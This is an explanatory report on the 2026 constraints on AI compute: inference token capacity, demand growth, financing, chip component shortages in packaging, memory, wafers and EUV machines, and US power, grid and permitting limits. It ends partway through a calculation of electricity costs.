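Take a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs that serves B users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The time needed for the whole batch, in milliseconds, is about:

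calculation: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

Reading the parameters a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Operators can overlap these memory reads with calculation by starting on the next batch's input while the memory is busy with the current answers, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two. With few users, memory is slower, and each extra user spreads the fixed reading time across more tokens. At about 870 users the two times are equal. Beyond that, calculation is slower and more users don't increase total output. The rack then produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

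No real rack reaches this speed. Epoch compared a fuller version of the model with 111 measured runs from InferenceX, a public collection of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and found that chips achieve about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. The 27,000 GB200 racks Nvidia had sold could together serve about 11 billion tokens a second, and adding the 21,000 GB300 racks brings the total to around 20 billion.

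That total holds only for short requests. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, about average for a request from a coding agent, the same chips produce 6 billion output tokens a second. Inputs of 128,000 tokens are 16 times as long as those in the short requests, and they cut output 40-fold, to 500 million tokens a second. Output falls partly because the chips must process more input for every token they write. The model also compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. The cache grows too, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token.

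Agents are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase, and they carry long inputs from step to step. A shift from chat to agents can therefore use up the supply of compute even if the number of answers stays the same.

### Ten times more tokens a year

Epoch expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, as fast as the chips' total computing speed. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so it isn't the limit in the long run. By comparison, Epoch found that the number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that the total for all providers also grew about tenfold, to 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

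The chips could serve that much. Google's count very probably includes input as well as output. If Exponential View's does too, and there are eight input tokens for each output token, 5 billion tokens a second would include only about 560 million output tokens, compared with a capacity of 20 billion.

Epoch also considered a more demanding case, heavy AI use by programmers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which is around a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 30 million people work as software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey said they used AI daily. If that share of all software engineers used AI this heavily, they would need between 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate and 4 billion at Apple's limit.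 The chips could just about meet the upper figure with 25,000 input tokens per request, but would fall short by a factor of eight with 128,000.

When demand would overtake supply depends heavily on where in this range demand is now. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year. With supply starting at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake it in less than five months if it started at 4 billion, but would take more than three years if it started at 200 million.

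The tenfold growth rate is also weak evidence about demand for large models. It describes tokens that providers served, so the chips of the time were enough to serve them. If tokens grew tenfold while compute roughly tripled, the average token took less compute to produce, or providers moved chips from other work to inference, or both. Epoch acknowledges that it does not know how much of the growth came from small models, how input lengths changed, or how far price cuts drove usage. The programmers' figure is an extrapolation from unusually heavy users at rich companies. The supply estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's AI compute, which understates supply, but it also assumes that every chip it counts is serving users rather than training models, which overstates it.

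Later evidence suggests that supply has grown faster than the 3.4-fold estimate. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total speed on 8-bit numbers had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed therefore yielded about 1.8 times as many agentic tokens as a year before. If the estimate of tenfold growth in demand is right, the gap would still be widening, but by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9.

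### Rationing in 2026

The shortage has directly affected customers of some AI companies. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages because the company's servers could not keep up. A company has to buy capacity before it knows how many customers it will have, so it loses money on idle machines if it buys too much and loses customers if it buys too little. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that frequent downtime pushed some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors. Anthropic also cut quotas at busy hours and offered incentives to use its models at quieter times.

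Subscription pricing makes this worse, because a subscriber who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that this is why limits apply mostly to subscriptions, while customers who pay per token can use as much as they pay for. Providers can also steer people towards cheaper models. ChatGPT by default picks a model to suit the question, and Anthropic made its mid-sized Sonnet model the default.

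Usage limits show that a company is short of compute at the price it charges, but they are much weaker evidence of a global shortage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it was trying to expand faster than the global supply was growing. Part of its shortage arose because other companies had already bought the chips.

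If demand does outrun supply generally, Epoch expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and go first to coding and other valuable work, while everyday users move to smaller models. Those users may not lose much, because smaller models have been catching up quickly with older large ones. The same improvement makes it hard to say how long a shortage would last, because more efficient models free up chips but also make new uses worthwhile, and nobody has a good estimate of which effect is larger.

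### Could the money run out first?

Buyers pay for chips and buildings years before they earn the cost back. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before investment. Since 2023 the spending had grown about 70% a year and the cash flow 23%. Epoch projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

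Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, calculated that five Big Tech companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. They cut share buybacks by 83%, and some raised money from investors. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter alone, while Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares.

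If both trends continued for another year, the five companies would spend about $1.26 trillion and generate about $890 billion, so they would need about $370 billion from elsewhere. Amazon and Alphabet together raised almost $90 billion in one quarter, which is roughly that pace, but the markets may not keep supplying that much for years. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, and that S&P is watching for signs that they have built too much. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day after its October results.

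Lenders also distinguish between borrowers. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) reported that S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, and that Meta disputes the assessment. Microsoft, by contrast, received about $115 billion of orders for a $25 billion bond sale.

Companies without such large cash flows need other ways to finance compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the loss on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. The largest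 part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion is for data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google backs part of the rent.

Epoch makes a good case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier. Investors lent much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off, and some lent without Broadcom's protection. But most of the money depended on backing from a supplier with a stake in the sale. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom and Google would face losses on their guarantees just as demand for their own products fell. The Information disagrees with Epoch and argues that capital, not compute, has become the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that one gigawatt of compute can cost as much as $50 billion. Its article introduces a discussion with executives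 of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller firms that rent out compute and have weaker credit than Microsoft.

A shortage of money would slow the growth of compute rather than stop it. The five companies' spending is growing 70% a year, and the compute sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. Assuming, as a rough guide, that their spending is typical of all buyers, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as a year before. If investors refused to fund the shortfall and spending grew only as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year, new compute would still grow about 1.8-fold a year.

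*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, but it attributed the cut to outside suppliers delivering computing capacity late. It still had $18.6 billion of cash left over in the quarter after its investments.

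## What limits the number of AI chips that can be made?

However much money buyers raise, they can get only the chips that factories produce. Since 2024, three inputs have in turn been the main limit on output: CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the rest of 2025, and TSMC's 3-nanometre logic wafers in 2026. The shortages overlapped. In October 2025, when memory was the scarcest input, TSMC's managers told investors that capacity was very tight in both wafer production and advanced packaging, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

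### Counting components

Suppliers don't publish how much of their capacity goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's component dataset gives quarterly estimates for 2024 and 2025 for four American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each firm sold and adds the firm's unsold chips. This adds many chips for Nvidia, which held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. American export restrictions had also left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that were designed for China and that it could not sell.

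Epoch then multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each input that one chip needs, and allows for waste. For memory the formula is:

HBM demand in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by packaging yield, the share of packages that work, allows for the memory lost in failed ones.

Epoch estimates the world's supply of each input differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so the world total is about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. For HBM, it relies mainly on the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

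Other analysts' estimates are similar. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 3-nanometre wafers for the same quarter, and JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch's estimate of 187,000. The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones because an error of a few weeks in the assumed production schedule puts chips in the wrong quarter.

| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
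|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

Their share of advanced logic wafers, from the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes, was about 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

Epoch AI's published shares differ because they cover different periods. For the inputs to chips produced in 2025, the shares are over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM and about 12% for advanced logic. That period starts in late 2024, when the packaging lines were almost full. For the calendar year 2025, the dataset gives 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. An Epoch article from May 2026 gives 80% to 85% of CoWoS for the months after the worst of the packaging shortage, and about 11% of logic for 2024 and 2025 together.

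### From packaging to memory

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly, from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. By mid-2025, stocks of chips that used CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging process, were building up, but CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needs for its Blackwell chips, remained in short supply.

Memory supply tightened as packaging supply eased, partly because newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 80 in the H100. Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the market doubled, which raised Nvidia's share from 46% to 69%.

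American export controls also moved memory from one set of buyers to another. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the controls took effect in December 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in that month alone. Chinese buying then collapsed. By Epoch's figures, the four American designers' purchases rose only from about $4.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $5.6 billion the following quarter, yet their share of supply jumped from 64% to 85%. That jump reflects the loss of Chinese customers more than scarcity. The later rise is better evidence of a shortage, because the four designers' purchases roughly doubled to almost $11 billion a quarter by the end of 2025.

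SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three makers of HBM, had effectively sold out by May 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them. It expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

The four designers' spending on components shows the same shift:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
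| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounts for almost two thirds of the increase.

### Why logic was the softer limit

TSMC's advanced wafer lines were also busy in 2024 and 2025, but most of their output went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Epoch thinks that Apple alone used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. The designers could have doubled their 10% share of advanced logic wafers if TSMC's other customers had given up about a ninth of theirs. But the designers already used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity, so to get more they had to wait for TSMC to build it.

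AI firms can win wafers from phone makers because each wafer earns far more as AI chips. But TSMC does not simply sell to the highest bidder. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip supply chain data firm SemiAnalysis, said that memory makers had raised prices steeply and TSMC had not. He said TSMC preferred customers whose demand looked steady, so it was keener to make Amazon's ordinary processors than Amazon's AI chips.

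Nvidia got the largest allocation by committing early. It signed non-cancellable orders, in some cases perhaps with deposits, and checked that its memory and circuit board suppliers could keep up. Google and Amazon ordered later, partly because some of their chips were delayed. In Patel's account, Google agreed to sell about a million of its TPUs to Anthropic before it saw how much its own demand would grow. When Google then asked TSMC for more, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel calls this a narrative he built from data on wafer orders and data centres, and neither Google nor TSMC has confirmed it.

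### The squeeze on 3-nanometre wafers

After the AI chip designers moved to the 3-nanometre node at about the same time, they could no longer easily get more wafers by taking phone makers' share. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use the node, as will most of the networking chips that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin. SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output by 2027, with more than 70% going to Nvidia alone. AI firms would then have little capacity left to take from other customers, as happened with packaging in 2024.

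Asked in January 2026 whether electricity was holding AI back, TSMC's managers said that the large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafer supply was now the bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, an annotated transcript of TSMC's earnings call. TSMC has reasons to stress demand for its product, but other evidence also points to a shortage. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, which is 20% to 30% more than Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 but still less than customers wanted.

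Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. In mid-2026 TSMC can make about 2 million of these wafers a year, enough for some 35 to 38 GW if all of them went into Rubin systems, or 30 to 33 GW if 86% did. Patel expected about 20 GW of new computing capacity in America in 2026, much of it with chips from the older 5-nanometre family.

Apple's move to the 2-nanometre node frees some 3-nanometre wafers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that 2-nanometre chips rose from 3% to 8% of TSMC's sales between the second and third quarters of 2026. Patel said in March that the new node suited only phone chips so far and that AI chips would follow. High-performance computing, a category that includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's third-quarter sales and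 phones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). So phone makers still buy a lot from TSMC, but a growing share of their chips is made on a node that current AI chips don't use.

### Buildings, machines and yields

A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months. The slowest part of the factory to build is often the clean room, where the air has to be almost free of particles. Patel says a factory replaces all of this air every three seconds. He expected clean rooms to be the tightest limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, because manufacturers had no space for more machines even when they could get them.

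Memory makers were particularly short of factory space. They lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. Patel says AI's demand for memory took about a year to affect prices, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. He therefore expected no significant new memory factories before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought an existing plant in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chip.

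Packaging lines are simpler, which is why TSMC could expand them so much in a year, but they also need machines that other customers want. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says delivery times for equipment, previously three to six months, had grown to as long as eight. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated for the year. It usually bargains for discounts, but it reportedly placed orders at existing prices so that the machines would arrive on time.

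Yield matters as much as floor space. If 90% of packages work instead of 98%, a designer needs about 9% more logic, memory and packaging to make the same number of chips. CoWoS-S reaches yields of 95% to 99%. CoWoS-L yields were lower until a change to Nvidia's design in late 2024, and Epoch still assumes a lower yield for it. Each generation of chips also takes longer to test. A Blackwell chip reportedly spends three to four times as long on test equipment as the previous generation, and Rubin could need up to seven times as long.

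Caution also slows expansion. Chip makers have lived through booms that ended in empty factories, and most of them don't expect as much demand as AI companies do. According to Patel, each firm in the supply chain builds a little less than its customer asks for, and these shortfalls add up by the time orders reach the companies that make chipmaking machines.

### Memory for AI and memory for phones

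HBM is made from the same kind of memory chip, called DRAM, that goes into phones and computers. But a wafer of HBM yields only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore leaves three or four fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for phones and computers.

AI chips could in principle use ordinary DRAM, which would get far more gigabytes out of the same wafers. The obstacle is the edge of the chip. All connections to memory leave through the edge, and a single die can measure at most 26 by 33 millimetres. Along about 13 millimetres of that edge, a stack of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, connects through 2,048 wires at about 10 billion transfers a second:

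2,048 bits × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

Ordinary DDR5 memory has only 64 to 128 wires in the same space and runs at about 8 billion transfers a second, which gives 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. That is 20 to 40 times slower, so the logic die would spend most of its time waiting for data. An operator could accept slower answers in exchange for cheaper tokens, but Patel doubts many customers would want that trade, since the most valuable work is usually urgent.

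Until new factories open, the extra memory for AI chips has to come from consumers. Patel estimated that the price of DRAM had tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, which raises the cost of the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone from about $50 to $150. Cheaper phones are affected more, because memory is a larger part of their cost and their makers have thinner margins. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Halving phone sales would free less than half of the memory that phones use, since most of the lost sales would be cheap models that contain little of it.

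Those projections are extreme, but their direction was right. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and price-sensitive markets, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). By then Apple had raised iPhone and MacBook prices, which Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) linked to the cost of memory.

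### How many chips could the world's EUV machines print?

Patel thinks that the limit will move again by 2028 or 2029, to ASML's EUV lithography machines. Both advanced logic and modern DRAM need them. His argument starts from the wafers that go into one gigawatt of Rubin chips:

| Wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | Together about 0.9 million |
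| DRAM | 170,000 | |

A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. About 20 of the roughly 70 rounds of lithography on a 3-nanometre wafer use EUV, which gives the 1.1 million passes in the first row. Patel does not divide the remaining 0.9 million between 5-nanometre and memory wafers, but even if each 5-nanometre wafer needed 20 passes, memory would account for nearly 0.8 million, or between four and five passes per memory wafer.

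He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt per year = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines, which cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data centre they make possible.

The world has 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700 by the end of the decade. Each gigawatt of AI chips made per year requires 3.5 machines, so if all 700 made AI chips, they could supply 200 GW a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

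Several of the assumptions are generous. Chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers also require EUV machines, so if AI got half of the machines, the ceiling would be 100 GW. ASML takes each machine apart to ship it and rebuilds it at the customer's factory, which takes many months, so machines delivered in 2030 would contribute little that year. Leaving them out lowers the ceiling from 200 GW to about 170 GW.

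Other assumptions in Patel's estimate are cautious. He deliberately ignores improvements in the machines' speed, though ASML is working to double the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the average machine exposed 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 machines and the ceiling would rise to about 275 GW. Memory makers also plan to build DRAM in three dimensions around the end of the decade, which would produce many more bits from each pass. The estimate assumes that every gigawatt will need as many wafers as it does with Rubin, although designers will have replaced Rubin well before 2030. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a ceiling in gigawatts understates the growth in computing power that the machines would allow.

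The least certain assumption may be that ASML can't build faster. Its suppliers include Zeiss, which makes about 18 extremely precise mirrors for each machine. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and they take years to train. But he also says that ASML and its suppliers haven't tried to expand massively because they don't believe the forecasts of demand. It's therefore unclear how much faster they could build if they tried, though lead times are so long that they would need to start soon to make much difference by 2030.

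Existing machines do not look like the limit yet. If all 250 to 300 of them made AI chips, they could supply 71 to 86 GW a year, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. That is twice what TSMC's 3-nanometre lines could support in mid-2026, which fits Patel's view that clean rooms will limit production first.

Whether EUV machines limit chip production by 2028 or 2029 depends on demand. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and chips become about 1.26 times as efficient each year, as Epoch's forecast for 2030 assumed, the power needed for new chips would double annually, from Patel's 20 GW in 2026 to 80 GW in 2028 and 160 GW in 2029. AI firms would reach the limit in 2028 if they had half the world's EUV machines, and in 2030 if they had all of them. Patel's date is therefore plausible if sales keep growing at this rate, but that would require buyers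 to finance 160 GW of new chips in 2029 alone.

Patel accepts that if compute became valuable enough, designers might avoid the ceiling by going back to 7-nanometre chips, which manufacturers can make without EUV, but he expects a large loss of performance. Smaller circuits fit more calculation onto one chip, and data moves far faster within a chip than between chips. He points out that Blackwell serves some models about 20 times as fast as the H100 generation, far more than the difference in rated speed. This example partly weakens his argument, because both generations use the same family of manufacturing processes. The gain therefore came from better design and networking, and some of it could be transferred to an older process.

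### The position in late 2026

In late 2026 TSMC was short of both wafers and packaging. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon had secured more 3-nanometre wafers for its AI chips. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) had found that some of the unmet demand was going to other chip manufacturers and to firms that package and test chips.

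The packaging shortage may be easing. The four designers' share of CoWoS fell after early 2025, and in March 2026 Patel described the shortage as one the industry had already worked through. TSMC is also adding a lot of capacity. Tom's Hardware cites estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable reports over 130,000 and over 200,000. Customers can also use rival methods, such as Intel's, and from 2028 the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries will make interposers for CoWoS under a five-year, $2 billion contract.

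Packaging probably became less scarce relative to wafers during 2026, but it was still in short supply. TSMC was reportedly considering raising the price of CoWoS packaging by 10% to 20% in late 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if its lines were idle. Server processors and custom AI chips now compete with GPUs for packaging. Packages are also getting larger, so each wafer yields fewer chips, and chip output grows more slowly than capacity measured in wafers. In July 2026 TSMC's managers said that packaging was still short and that competitors' packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In October its finance chief promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand.

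The signs of a shortage were stronger for wafers. At the ground-breaking for TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona, Wei joked, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," as Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked him for more from the same stage. Hock Tan of Broadcom said he often asked Wei for more too because his company's orders were so strong, according to 世界新聞網's *台積電亞利桑納P5新廠動土 庫克、蘇姿丰都想喊話更多產能*.

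Wei jokingly blamed equipment makers. 聯合新聞網 reports that he pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told his customers to complain to them. The joke suited TSMC, but it matches the longer delivery times and suggests that machines began to limit production earlier than Patel expected. The shortage extended beyond EUV machines, since Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines for other steps, such as depositing and etching material.

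TSMC kept its 2026 investment plan at $60 billion to $64 billion in October, but it added a 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, to the three it was already planning around the world. It also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. The Tainan factory should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網, about when Patel expects the new memory factories to open.

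## Do electricity and construction limit the building of data centres?

AI chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with power, cooling and a network. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has argued that this stage is limiting the American expansion. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on the country's computing capacity, and another, *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, calls power the binding constraint on AI progress. In January 2026, however, TSMC's managers said the bottleneck was their own wafers.

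Some companies have power but lack chips, while others are still waiting for power to run the chips they have. In 2026 delays in getting power held up many American sites, but chip production probably did more to limit the country's total computing capacity.

### Waiting for a connection

Before a grid operator connects a new power station, its engineers simulate how electricity would flow at times of peak demand. If the station would overload a line or a transformer, the utility has to upgrade that equipment. The median power station waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Data centres join a separate queue that works similarly. Delays to power stations hurt them too, because a region that is short of generation has little spare electricity for a large new user.

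Grid operators mostly handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place in the queue. Developers therefore file requests for projects they may never build, and sometimes file the same project at several sites. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can delay projects later in the queue, because the operator calculated their costs assuming the withdrawn project's grid upgrades would be built, and must then recalculate them. Studying projects in groups reduces this rework, but the backlog has kept growing.

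In Texas it is hard to tell real demand from speculation. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. In October 2025, data centres were asking to connect 143.5 GW to it. By August 2026, requests from all large users had reached 474 GW, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is about five times the grid's record peak. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 GW in the next, and left 373 totalling 302.2 GW out of its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Most of the queue was therefore unlikely to need power soon, but the top tier alone equals about 70% of the record peak.

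PJM, which operates the electricity grid from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. The region's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion for the capacity it did buy, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

### Turbines, transformers and electricians

More power stations would help only if developers could get the equipment. Three firms, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens, make the turbines for combined-cycle gas plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. In the interview with Patel of SemiAnalysis, the host put their joint capacity at about 60 GW a year for all customers. Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The host also cited Elon Musk's claim that the wait for a particular turbine blade runs past 2030.

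Waits for transformers have grown as well. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts them at 24 to 30 months before the AI expansion and four to five years in 2026. It also identifies China as the largest producer of the transformers and switchgear that connect data centres to the grid.

Construction labour is scarce too. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that ratio, building 100 GW would take more than 400,000 workers. The host guessed that the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel called labour a very large constraint and expected electricians' wages to double or triple. But he expected builders to need fewer people per site, because factories in Asia would ship whole rows of servers with the power and cooling already installed.

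The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that gas turbines and engines will be the dominant power option for the next two to five years, and that new nuclear plants and transmission lines for distant wind and solar power will become feasible only in five to ten years.

### Opposition and the Texas pause

Residents near planned data centres complain about noise, light and water use, and many fear higher electricity bills. The evidence on bills is mixed. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which found that states where electricity use grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Utilities can spread the cost of existing lines over more sales, but if they have to build new lines and the data centre doesn't pay for them, other customers do. In the PJM region, wholesale prices in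 the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame PJM's demand forecasts instead.

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join Texas's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large users and its approvals for data centres of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. Texas had seemed the easiest place to build, and in March Patel had recommended it to developers who wanted to avoid red tape.

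Abbott presented this as a pause on all new data centres, but ERCOT had no authority over smaller sites or over those that generate their own power, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On 21 September he closed much of that gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits, which developers may need to build an on-site power station or take water from a river. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) noted that the order had no fixed end date.

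The permit freeze ended in mid-November. One of the first approvals was an air pollution permit for SpaceX's $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause still appeared to be in force at the end of the month. In early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT had answers from 95% of the projects it was auditing and planned to finish by 10 December, a week before the state's utility commission was due to discuss the findings.

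Four months is short compared with the years that a connection can take. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, may stop construction for longer. She takes office in January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

Developers are challenging moratoria on data centres in court, arguing that the bans are unconstitutional, according to a report by the news site Heatmap listed in the newsletter Faster, Please! Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States, although American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

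### What the electricity costs

Electricity is a small part of the price of AI compute. Suppose that one gigawatt of computing equipment runs all year and that power costs $70 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $70 ≈ $0.61 billion

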